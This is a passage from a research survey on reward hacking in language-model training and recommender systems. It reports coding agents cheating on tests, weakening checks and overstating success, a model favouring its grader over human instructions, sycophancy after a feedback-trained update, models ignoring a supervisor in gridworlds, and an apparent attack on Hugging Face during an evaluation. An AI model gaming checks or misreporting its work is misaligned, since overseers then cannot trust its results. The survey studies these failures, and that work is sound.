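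The other preprint reaches a similar result with milder auxiliary measures. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) rewarded mathematics answers for accuracy, for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags, and for length. Each measure ran from 0 to 1, and all three had equal weight. The length measure gave full credit to anything up to 2,800 tokens and fell to zero at 3,000, so it gave the model no reason to write very short answers.

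Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Responses became much shorter, and most were wrong answers in the right format. Such a response earns 2 points, while a correct one in the same format earns 3, so the best policy under the reward was also the best for the designer, but training failed to find it. Yuan and colleagues argue that once nearly all the responses in a group are wrong and well formatted, GRPO has few correct answers to reinforce and the model gets stuck. This failure differs from misweighting, in which even a perfect optimiser would do the wrong thing.

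The 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on three sets of competition-style problems fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% by the end. Doubling the weight on accuracy relative to each of the other measures raised the final average only to 45.9%.

Fixed weights didn't always do this. With the same equal weights, DeepSeek-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 8.5% to 15.9%. Its format score also rose, from 20% to 98%, so the easy measures and the hard one improved together. The models' starting points may explain the difference. The Qwen model already solved most of these problems, so writing less could lower its accuracy a lot, while the DeepSeek model solved few to begin with.

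The choice of algorithm also mattered. When PPO replaced GRPO with the same equal weights, the Qwen model's accuracy was 54.3%, close to where it started. Its format score was much lower, at 53%, so the model seems to have learned the shortcut less thoroughly under PPO. These are mostly single training runs, so small differences are unreliable, but a 17-point gap between the two algorithms suggests that the weights alone don't explain the failure.

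Yuan and colleagues found a related problem in answers that had to cite sources. In one case, the retrieved documents named the person the question asked about, Rob Davies. The model cited the relevant document and wrote fluently about the Department of Trade and Industry but didn't name him. The response earned credit on the citation measure for the supporting evidence, even though it never answered the question.

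### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

Li and colleagues propose a *gate*, which gives auxiliary credit only to responses that satisfy the primary measure. With correctness P and brevity A, each 0 or 1, the reward is

R = P × (1 + λA) / (1 + λ)

where λ sets the size of the bonus for brevity. With λ at 1, a wrong answer earns 0 at any length, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a short correct answer earns 1. In a group with no correct answers, all rewards are now zero, so a guess can't gain an advantage by being brief. With more auxiliary measures, the formula adds a term for each of them above and below the line.

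Li and colleagues prove that, in the three-action model, the gate leads GRPO to the attempt from any starting policy and for any positive λ, provided an attempt can succeed. In the experiments, the 4B model with a gated brevity reward had a pass@4 of 0.581, compared with 0.634 for correctness alone, and its responses were 44% shorter. Accuracy at 1.7B varied only between 25% and 28% as λ ranged from 0.25 to 4, so the method doesn't seem to need careful tuning.

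Although the gate gives no reward for short, wrong responses, they made up 39% of the 1.7B model's responses, compared with about 7% after training on correctness alone. The model had learned to be brief on problems it could solve and apparently carried the habit over to problems it couldn't. For two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, the gated brevity reward reduced accuracy from 77% to 66% and 63%. Some ungated methods did nearly as well on these models, because the models managed to reason within their shorter limit.

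A simpler rule, taking the smaller of the two scores, also gives no reward to a short wrong answer, but it failed, with a pass@4 of 0.219 at 4B in the brevity setting. This is probably because it also gives no reward to a long correct answer, which makes an occasionally correct guess easier to learn than a short solution. The gate avoids this problem by rewarding correctness regardless of length.

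In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) had already described a similar rule, which sets an easy measure to zero unless a harder one reaches a threshold. They found that the rule improved the measure they cared about more than a larger weight did, and that weights worked more predictably once the rule was in place, since the easy measure could no longer dominate.

A gate requires someone to decide which measure comes first. Li and colleagues automate the choice by training a separate copy of the model on each measure alone for 300 steps. They then calculate each copy's per-token KL divergence from the original model and choose the measure with the smallest divergence as the *anchor*, the measure that the others depend on. They reason that training on a measure with an easy exploit will pull the model towards responses it would almost never have written before, such as the same bare answer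 every time. In every setting they tested, correctness moved the model least, and the auxiliary measures moved it between 2.8 and 23 times as far.

The direction of the comparison matters because this form of the divergence averages over the trained copy's responses, which include the new behaviour. Averaging over the original model's responses misses that behaviour, and would have made brevity the anchor for the 4B model.

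However, a small change in the model is a questionable sign of a good measure. If nearly every response already satisfies a measure, the model has almost nothing to learn from it, so training on it would barely change the model and the measure could become the anchor. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low divergence doesn't guarantee agreement with the true objective. A developer who already knows that correctness matters most also has little need for the test.

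They also tried using the usual KL penalty to prevent collapse under the plain sum. The models still collapsed with a small coefficient, and with one a hundred times larger they learned so little that their accuracy stayed close to its untrained level.

### Normalising each measure separately

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that GRPO gives more influence to measures that vary more. If two unrelated measures have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with GRPO's advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so the model is trained almost entirely on the second. MO-GRPO instead calculates a separate advantage for each measure and adds the advantages with equal weight, which makes both correlations 0.71.

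The clearest example in the MO-GRPO paper is translation from English into easily readable Japanese. One measure scored accuracy and the other readability, and the readability scores varied more. Under ordinary GRPO, a Llama model avoided difficult Japanese words until it stopped writing Japanese. One English output scored 0.99 for readability. A separate language model, acting as judge, preferred the GRPO model's translations to the untrained model's 36% of the time, compared with 69% for MO-GRPO. The example shows that when a flawed measure varies more than the others, exploiting its flaw can become the model's main behaviour. It isn't a pure case of sound measures combined badly, because a readability measure that scores English text so highly is clearly flawed.

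GDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, also normalises each measure separately, then normalises the combined advantages again across the whole training batch. They designed it to recover information that is lost when the measures are summed. Suppose a group contains two responses, one of which satisfies no measure. GRPO gives the other response the same advantage whether it satisfies one measure or two, while GDPO gives it twice the advantage for satisfying two. On AIME, a set of difficult competition problems, GDPO gave accuracy up to 6.3 percentage points higher than GRPO and kept more responses short. Other researchers have started to use GDPO, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, a 2026 preprint, trains a model with it to search for information.

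Normalising each measure separately gives them all a similar influence, which is a problem if one should matter more. In MO-GRPO, normalisation cancels any weight a designer has already applied to a measure. GDPO applies weights after normalisation, so they keep some effect. However, Liu and colleagues found that a model may still concentrate on the easier measure unless the weights differ greatly, and sometimes even then.

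The 2026 comparisons support this. In Li and colleagues' brevity setting, MO-GRPO reached a pass@4 of 0.217 at 4B, almost the same as the plain sum. Theorem 1 doesn't cover MO-GRPO, and in the three-action model it can keep attempting the problem when enough responses are both correct and brief, but it still failed in these training runs. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, GDPO's average accuracy was 52.5%, above GRPO's 37.5% but below the untrained model's 55.9%.

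### Changing the weights during training

Yuan and colleagues' own remedy adjusts the weights as training proceeds. For each measure, it calculates a priority from three factors, multiplies them together, and scales the results so that the weights average 1:

priority = shortfall × volatility × stagnation

The shortfall factor is large when a measure's average score is below the average of all the measures. The volatility factor is 1 plus a multiple of the measure's standard deviation divided by its mean, so it is large when the measure's scores are uneven. The stagnation factor is large when a measure has stopped improving or is getting worse. The shortfall and stagnation factors both use the smooth function ln(1 + e^x), which is always positive, so no weight reaches zero.

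Suppose accuracy, format and length are each scored 0 or 1, and their averages have held steady at 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. With the settings Yuan and colleagues used for mathematics, accuracy gets a weight of about 2.7 and the other two about 0.14 each. A wrong answer with perfect format and length then earns about 0.3, instead of the 2 it would earn if every weight were 1. A correct answer that fails on both format and length earns about 2.7 instead of 1.

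They compared this method with fixed weights and with two rules from DRBO, an earlier method by Chen and colleagues (2025). One rule gives more weight to measures with low scores, and the other to measures that have recently improved most. The table gives the Qwen model's average scores, in percent.

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
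| Fixed and equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| DRBO, low scores | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 |
| DRBO, recent improvement | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

The adaptive weights gave the best accuracy, but format scores were about 24 points lower and length scores about 25 points lower than with fixed weights. On the hardest problems, only 43% of responses had the right format, because many reached the token limit before closing their tags. When the three measures are averaged equally, the method did worse than every other form of training in the table. It is better only if accuracy matters more than the other two measures. That priority seems reasonable for mathematics, but a developer whose software can't read a badly formatted answer might prefer the second DRBO rule.

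The gain over the untrained model is also less certain than the table suggests. The 60.7% comes from the best of the settings Yuan and colleagues tried. The weakest reached 54.5%, well above fixed weights but slightly below the untrained model. Adaptive weights improved the average score by less than one point on open-ended questions, where helpfulness, correctness and coherence tended to rise together and so seldom conflicted.

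*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, uses a simpler signal, the standard deviation of a measure divided by its mean. When nearly every response satisfies a measure, the remaining differences are mostly noise, and normalising each measure separately amplifies that noise. In one example with four responses, normalising a nearly perfect measure turns random differences of 0.05 into advantages of 1.41. A real difference on the other measure becomes 1.73, and the combined ranking puts the wrong response first. SAW reduces the weight on the nearly perfect measure. If one measure has a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and another has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the second gets 97% of the weight.

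The improvements were small. On a test of whether models call software tools correctly, SAW raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 32.6% to 33.5% with GRPO and from 33.8% to 34.0% with GDPO. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 0.1 percentage points with GRPO and 1.0 with GDPO.

In the tool-calling task, correctness stopped improving after about 25 to 30 steps, while format was still near zero and improved only later. SAW therefore moved weight towards format and away from correctness, the measure of the task itself. That did no apparent harm here, because the model had already learned most of what it could from the correctness reward. But neither a low score nor a wide spread shows that a measure is important. He and colleagues let designers multiply the automatic weights by fixed priorities, so someone still has to decide how much each measure should count.

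## What have deployed systems done when trained on measured outcomes?

A failure in a deployed system seldom shows what a particular weight did. Companies rarely publish the rewards they train on, and they often change several things at once, whereas a controlled experiment can change a single measure or weight. These failures do show that gaming occurs outside the laboratory, and sometimes a leak or a developer's account reveals part of the cause. The best-documented weights are those of Facebook's news feed.

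### Facebook's points for engagement

Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) explain in *Choosing the Right Weights* that most widely used recommender systems first predict several behaviours, such as whether a user will click on, like or share a post, and then rank posts by a weighted sum of the predictions. Employees usually choose the weights using user surveys, their own judgement and A/B tests, which give two versions of a product to different groups of users. Twitter has published its weights on ten behaviours, but most platforms' weights are known only from leaks, if at all.

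In 2018, after a decline in engagement, Facebook redesigned its feed to promote what it called "meaningful social interactions". *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* quotes the point values that the Wall Street Journal reported.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

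Facebook also applied multipliers that depended on the relationship between the people involved. Without the multipliers, a post with 100 likes and no other engagement earns 100 points. A post with 10 likes, 10 angry reactions and 5 long comments earns 10 + 50 + 150 = 210 points, even if all five comments are insults.

Nieman Lab (2021), summarising leaked documents, reports that Facebook introduced reactions because people were talking to each other less on the site. In 2017, Facebook began giving a reaction five times the value of a like, because choosing an emoji took an extra step and suggested that the post had made a stronger impression. At least one employee questioned what this would do to the feed.

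Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out that the weight applied to all five new emojis, including "love" and "haha", although accounts of the leak often describe it as a reward for anger. Reason (2021) adds that people clicked "love" about 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times, a ratio of about 26 to 1. This is a fair correction, but totals for the whole site don't determine how a particular post ranks. A post still earned as many points from 1,000 angry reactions as from 5,000 likes.

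### What the research on the angry weight found

According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, internal research in 2018 found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain toxic content, low-quality news, and misinformation about politics and health. This correlation doesn't show that the weight on angry reactions helped such posts spread, since they would probably anger people whatever the weight. This kind of content spread less after Facebook reduced the weight, which is better evidence of an effect.

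Facebook eventually cut the weight on "angry" to zero and made "love" and "sad" worth two likes each, according to Input's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a 'Like'*. Input attributes the change to evidence that users disliked seeing angry reactions, not to concern about the effect on society. In Pan and colleagues' terms, the original fault looks more like a wrong measure than a misweighting. Facebook wanted meaningful interaction but measured strong feeling, and no single weight on all reactions could have separated the two.

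The documents also suggest that people outside Facebook adapted to the weights. Milli and colleagues quote a leaked document in which European political parties complained that the change had "forced them to skew negative" in their posts. The chief executive of BuzzFeed warned Facebook that the new weights encouraged people to produce divisive content. These complaints show what the people complaining believed, or wanted Facebook to believe, but not how much the content changed. A party that already preferred attacking its opponents also had a reason to blame the algorithm.

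If the parties were right, people did much of the gaming in this case. The ranker only sorted posts by score, and publishers learned which posts scored well. This makes the effect of a weight harder to predict than in a simulator, because the weights also affect which posts are available to rank.

Outside researchers have trouble isolating the effect of any one change. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) tracks reactions to news over nearly a decade, a period that includes the 2018 redesign and many other changes. It notes that platforms often introduce changes gradually and around major events, such as elections or the COVID-19 pandemic, and that users' behaviour in turn affects the algorithm. A fall in reactions to news is therefore evidence about Facebook's decisions as a whole, but only weak evidence about whether five points was the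 wrong weight for an emoji reaction.

### How should a platform choose its weights?

Milli and colleagues model the choice with one user and two producers, who each make one item. On reflection, the user values one item more than the other. The platform wants to rank that item first but can only use predictions of the user's behaviour.

Behaviours differ in *value-faithfulness*, which is how much more likely a user is to show the behaviour for a better item than for a worse one. A like is usually more faithful than a click, because people click on many things they don't value. Behaviours also differ in noise, the variance of the platform's predictions, which tends to be larger when there is less data. Some behaviours are also more *strategy-robust*, meaning they are harder for producers to manipulate. For example, a misleading title can attract clicks without making the item better.

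If producers don't manipulate anything, the best weights for the user follow a simple rule:

weight on a behaviour ∝ value-faithfulness / variance

Suppose clicks have a value-faithfulness of 1 and a variance of 1, while likes have a value-faithfulness of 3 and a variance of 6. Likes should get half the weight of clicks, because they are three times as faithful but have six times the variance. With those weights, the better item ranks first about 87% of the time. If the platform ignored noise and gave likes three times the weight of clicks, the better item would rank first 83% of the time.

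When producers can manipulate behaviour, each puts effort into a behaviour in proportion to its weight divided by the difficulty of manipulating it. Both producers face the same difficulty and make the same effort, so the ranking doesn't change. The producers waste effort, but the user loses nothing. To protect producers, the platform should give more weight to behaviours that are hard to manipulate. The best weights for the user are the same as without manipulation, because the difficulty of manipulation doesn't affect the user. Producers waste the most effort when predictions are moderately noisy. Extra effort is unlikely to change the order if predictions are almost exact, and it makes little difference if they are very noisy.

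The conclusion that gaming doesn't hurt users is hard to accept outside the model. It depends on manipulation leaving an item's value unchanged, whereas the political parties complained that the weights had changed what they wrote. It also depends on honest producers being able to manipulate as easily as dishonest ones. If either condition fails, gaming can hurt users too.

Milli and colleagues also used the approach to design weights for Facebook, using data on about 70 million web addresses shared there. Their weights gave users more value than weights that ignored noise. They also reduced misinformation and favoured higher-quality websites, although the definition of user value included neither. These results are encouraging, but people wrote the posts under Facebook's own weights, so the data can't show how publishers would respond to new ones.

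### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and users found that it had become sycophantic. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy of its GPT-4o update to focusing too much on short-term feedback, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's longer account of 2 May, states that the company's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. It adds that the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The update had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

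OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Adding a new measure can do this even if the existing weights stay the same. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and user feedback scores the flattering answer 0.3 higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and feedback has a weight of 0.5, the honest answer leads by 0.05. If feedback also has a weight of 1, the flattering answer leads by 0.1. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI published neither the weights nor a full description of the primary signal.

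The added feedback signal, the sycophancy and the withdrawal of the update are documented, but the causal link between the signal and the sycophancy is OpenAI's own inference. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment in which each change "may have played a part". OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without the feedback signal, which would have been the obvious test.

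The account better explains why nobody stopped the release. OpenAI's deployment checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its general tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were positive.

Those A/B tests drew on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. OpenAI therefore trained the update partly on the same kind of feedback that it later used in approving the release. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the test, so the test can't reveal the problem. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests and block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

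### A reward that spread goblins

A year later, OpenAI traced a more trivial habit to one part of a reward, with better evidence. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality with its own reward signal. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

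The personality's instructions asked for playful language, so the concentration of creature words alone didn't show that the reward was responsible. OpenAI therefore compared outputs from the same training tasks with and without those words. The Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with creature words higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. The account of the GPT-4o update includes no such direct finding about what a measure rewarded.

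OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The company infers that the habit spread from one setting to the other. This may be partly because it used some of the model's outputs as examples for later training, which made the model more likely to use the words and so produced more such examples. Li and colleagues' mathematics models similarly gave shorter responses even on problems where brevity earned no reward.

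Removing the reward didn't immediately end the habit. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, dropped the reward signal and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never offered that personality with it. A designer who sets a bad weight to zero may also have to clean up data that the earlier reward helped produce. OpenAI again published no reward weights, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a smaller weight would have been harmless.

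### Coding agents that cheat on tests

Developers can reward a coding agent for passing tests, which are easy to run and seem objective. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review. The agent was not necessarily gaming the tests, because an agent can try to complete a task and still neglect whatever the tests don't check.

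Other behaviour is harder to excuse. METR's June 2025 report on reward hacking included an experiment that varied the wording of a prompt. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results.

| Wording of the request | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
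| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

The differences between the wordings may be noise. If METR ran each wording 20 times, for example, 80% and 95% would differ by only three runs. But none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour. METR also read the models' written reasoning and concluded that they cheated knowing it went against users' intentions.

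Reported rates of reward hacking from 2026 vary with what the testers counted. Rogero reports that METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 try to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one coding benchmark. The software company Cursor used another model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a different benchmark, and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. In transcripts of ordinary coding sessions, the research organisation Transluce found that agents often overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and it classed nearly 2% of the transcripts as severe. The last figure is the closest to everyday use, but it relies on a different definition, so comparing it with the others doesn't show how much cheating differs between tests and everyday use.

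None of these rates shows what reward a model was trained on. Training on tests may have taught the models to cheat on tests, and Rogero cites some support for this. In a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a model called o3 increasingly favoured the grader over human instructions when the two conflicted as training progressed. But this finding doesn't explain any particular model's cheating rate or attribute it to the weight given to any measure.

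### One model, three time horizons

Cheating can also make a system's ability hard to measure. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

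In the resulting evaluation, METR (2026) counted a score improvement as cheating if it came from exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task disallowed. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
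|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR in effect had to choose a weight of 0 or 1 for a success obtained by cheating, and the choice changed the estimate more than twentyfold. A weight of 0 is too harsh if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly, and a weight of 1 is too generous because finding a leaked answer is not equivalent to doing hours of work. Discarding the attempts left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

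The cheating rate is also uncertain, because it includes only the cheating METR detected, and METR believes that prompts and task wording affect the rate. METR found the model's open misbehavior somewhat reassuring, because a model that seemed to cheat much less might only have learned to hide its cheating. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR reports changing no conclusions as a result.

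In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, during an evaluation. Rogero describes the attack as an apparent attempt to cheat on the assigned tests. If so, changing the weights on the measures would not have helped, because a stolen answer scores well under any weighting.

### Known rewards in small grid worlds

Researchers can't retrain a commercial model with one part of its reward changed, so Çağatan and Zhao used the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of tasks from 2017 whose rewards are public. They first tested four existing models for 100 episodes per task. The prompt gave the grid, the agent's position in the story and the available actions, but not the goal. The table shows some of the average scores.

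| Task | Model | Visible reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Tomato watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Boat race | GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Boat race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |

In the supervisor task, a short route crosses a forbidden tile, and the visible reward deducts points for this only when a supervisor is present. Every model took the short route whether or not a supervisor was present. There is a gap between the rewards, but the behavior looks more like ignoring the supervisor than exploiting the supervisor's absence.

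The hidden reward can also be misleading. In a task about accepting shutdown, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a high hidden reward of 41.3, but its reasoning showed that it walked into the shutdown tile because it mistook the tile for an object to collect.

The boat race rewards the agent for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designers want it to complete laps, which a hidden reward measures. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one arrow. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned more of both rewards. To check whether some models hadn't understood the task, Çağatan and Zhao explicitly told another Qwen model to complete laps. Its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned without that instruction.

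The training experiments give clearer evidence about cause. Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. The models started near the bottom on both rewards, and the gap between the two appeared only later, so training on the visible reward produced the gap. In the boat race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models settled into stepping back and forth, which earned a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero.

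Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration, because the models never discovered laps. But the Thinking model's laps earned a visible reward of only 24, barely more than a boat would get for going nowhere, so better exploration might not have helped much. In the supervisor task, prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut but didn't prevent it, and neither a longer memory of past moves nor credit for individual steps helped. A mild bonus for varied outputs changed little, and one ten times larger made the models incoherent.

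Training failed on one task even though the visible reward was the true one. An agent had to cross an island to a goal without entering the water, and lost a point for every step. Smaller models treated the water as the goal and headed straight into it. An agent that drowned early lost fewer points than one that wandered for a long time, so GRPO reinforced early drowning whenever no attempt in the group reached the goal. A smaller penalty per step might have weakened that incentive, but Çağatan and Zhao didn't vary the penalty.

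## Does stronger optimisation make gaming worse?

Stronger optimisation makes an agent more likely to find a flaw in its reward, but also better at the intended job. The net effect on true reward can be positive or negative, depending partly on what makes the optimisation stronger.

A developer can optimise more strongly by training a larger model, training it for longer, or drawing more samples from it. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This optimises the output without changing the model. Researchers often compare training and sampling by their KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, this is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for 10 samples and 5.9 for 1,000.

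KL divergence is an imperfect measure of optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning moves a policy much further by this measure than best-of-n does for the same improvement. They advise against using it to compare the two methods.

### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how true reward changes as optimisation gets stronger. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to mark the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n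 or PPO.

The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the change in gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data. A larger α makes the gold score rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. The gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1).

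Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 (invented values). The best-of-n peak is then at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4. Reaching it takes about 147 samples.

| Samples | KL divergence | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Ten samples already give most of the peak gain, and drawing seven times the optimal number loses only 5% of it. Losing all of it would take about 24 million samples. If a more reliable proxy halved β, the peak distance and the peak gain would both double.

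Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

### What moves the peak?

Larger proxy reward models and more training data both led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Policy size mattered much less, although the comparison covered only two sizes, which is too few to establish a trend. The policy with 6 billion parameters started out better and so gained less than the one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

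The experiment used GPT-3 models, and its "true" reward, the gold score, was also a model's output, so the experiment could not detect differences between that score and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that the formulas may fail for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward.

Direct alignment algorithms train a language model on people's choices between responses, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these algorithms when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline.

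Using a larger reward model looks like a less dependable way to reduce gaming. *HARVE* (2026), a preprint, tested eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of responses, one good and one written to exploit a reward model. The models ranked the good response higher in 68% to 84% of pairs. The largest did worse than several smaller ones, including one with 3 billion parameters, on most kinds of exploit. The models differ in more than size, so this result doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' controlled comparison.

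### Why doesn't true reward just level off?

Random error alone would not make the true score fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise follow bell curves of equal width. A response with a proxy score 4 points above average then has an expected true score 2 points above average. Stronger selection therefore still raises the true score, on average by half as much as it raises the proxy score.

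Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those on which the reward model was trained. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. One remedy is to collect new labels during training. By their formula, dividing training into k equal stages and retraining the reward model between them would raise the final gold score by βd log k. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage.

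### Drawing more samples without losing accuracy

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) analyses best-of-n and related methods mathematically. Its main theorem is that expected true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows for a steady rise, which involves no hacking.

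The theorem as stated is too broad because it covers any true reward that is bounded and never negative. If the correct responses are those with proxy scores between the 50th and 90th percentiles, plus those in the top 0.1%, one sample is correct 40% of the time. Best-of-n is correct 61% of the time with 3 samples, 5% with 45, and over 99% with 5,000, so true reward rises, falls and rises again. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, as when a reward model is reliable up to some score and misleading above it. This may be the usual case, but a developer who has found one peak can't be sure it is the only one.

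Khalaf and colleagues also test a gentler method called soft best-of-n, which picks a response at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). If three responses score 0, 0.5 and 1 and λ is 2, their chances are 9%, 24% and 67%. When λ is zero, the scores have no effect, and when λ is very large, the method is nearly the same as ordinary best-of-n.

In one test, the proxy equalled the true reward except among the top-scoring 5% of responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. The method for choosing λ needs true scores for a set of sample responses. When a trained proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best λ was zero.

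*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), a preprint, presents a method that does not need true scores. A small network is trained to predict the reward model's internal features on a language model's ordinary responses. The predictions tend to be poor for unusual responses, where the reward is also least reliable, so the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward score. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at the best number of samples and at 512 samples.

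| How the response is chosen | GSM8K, best / 512 | MATH-500, best / 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best / 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the penalty removed most of the decline. Yu and colleagues had trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K, yet it also helped on the other two benchmarks. On those two, however, using the penalty alone to choose the most typical response worked better than any method that used the reward model. Part of the improvement there therefore came from ignoring the reward model, which was a poor measure.

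### The angle between two rewards

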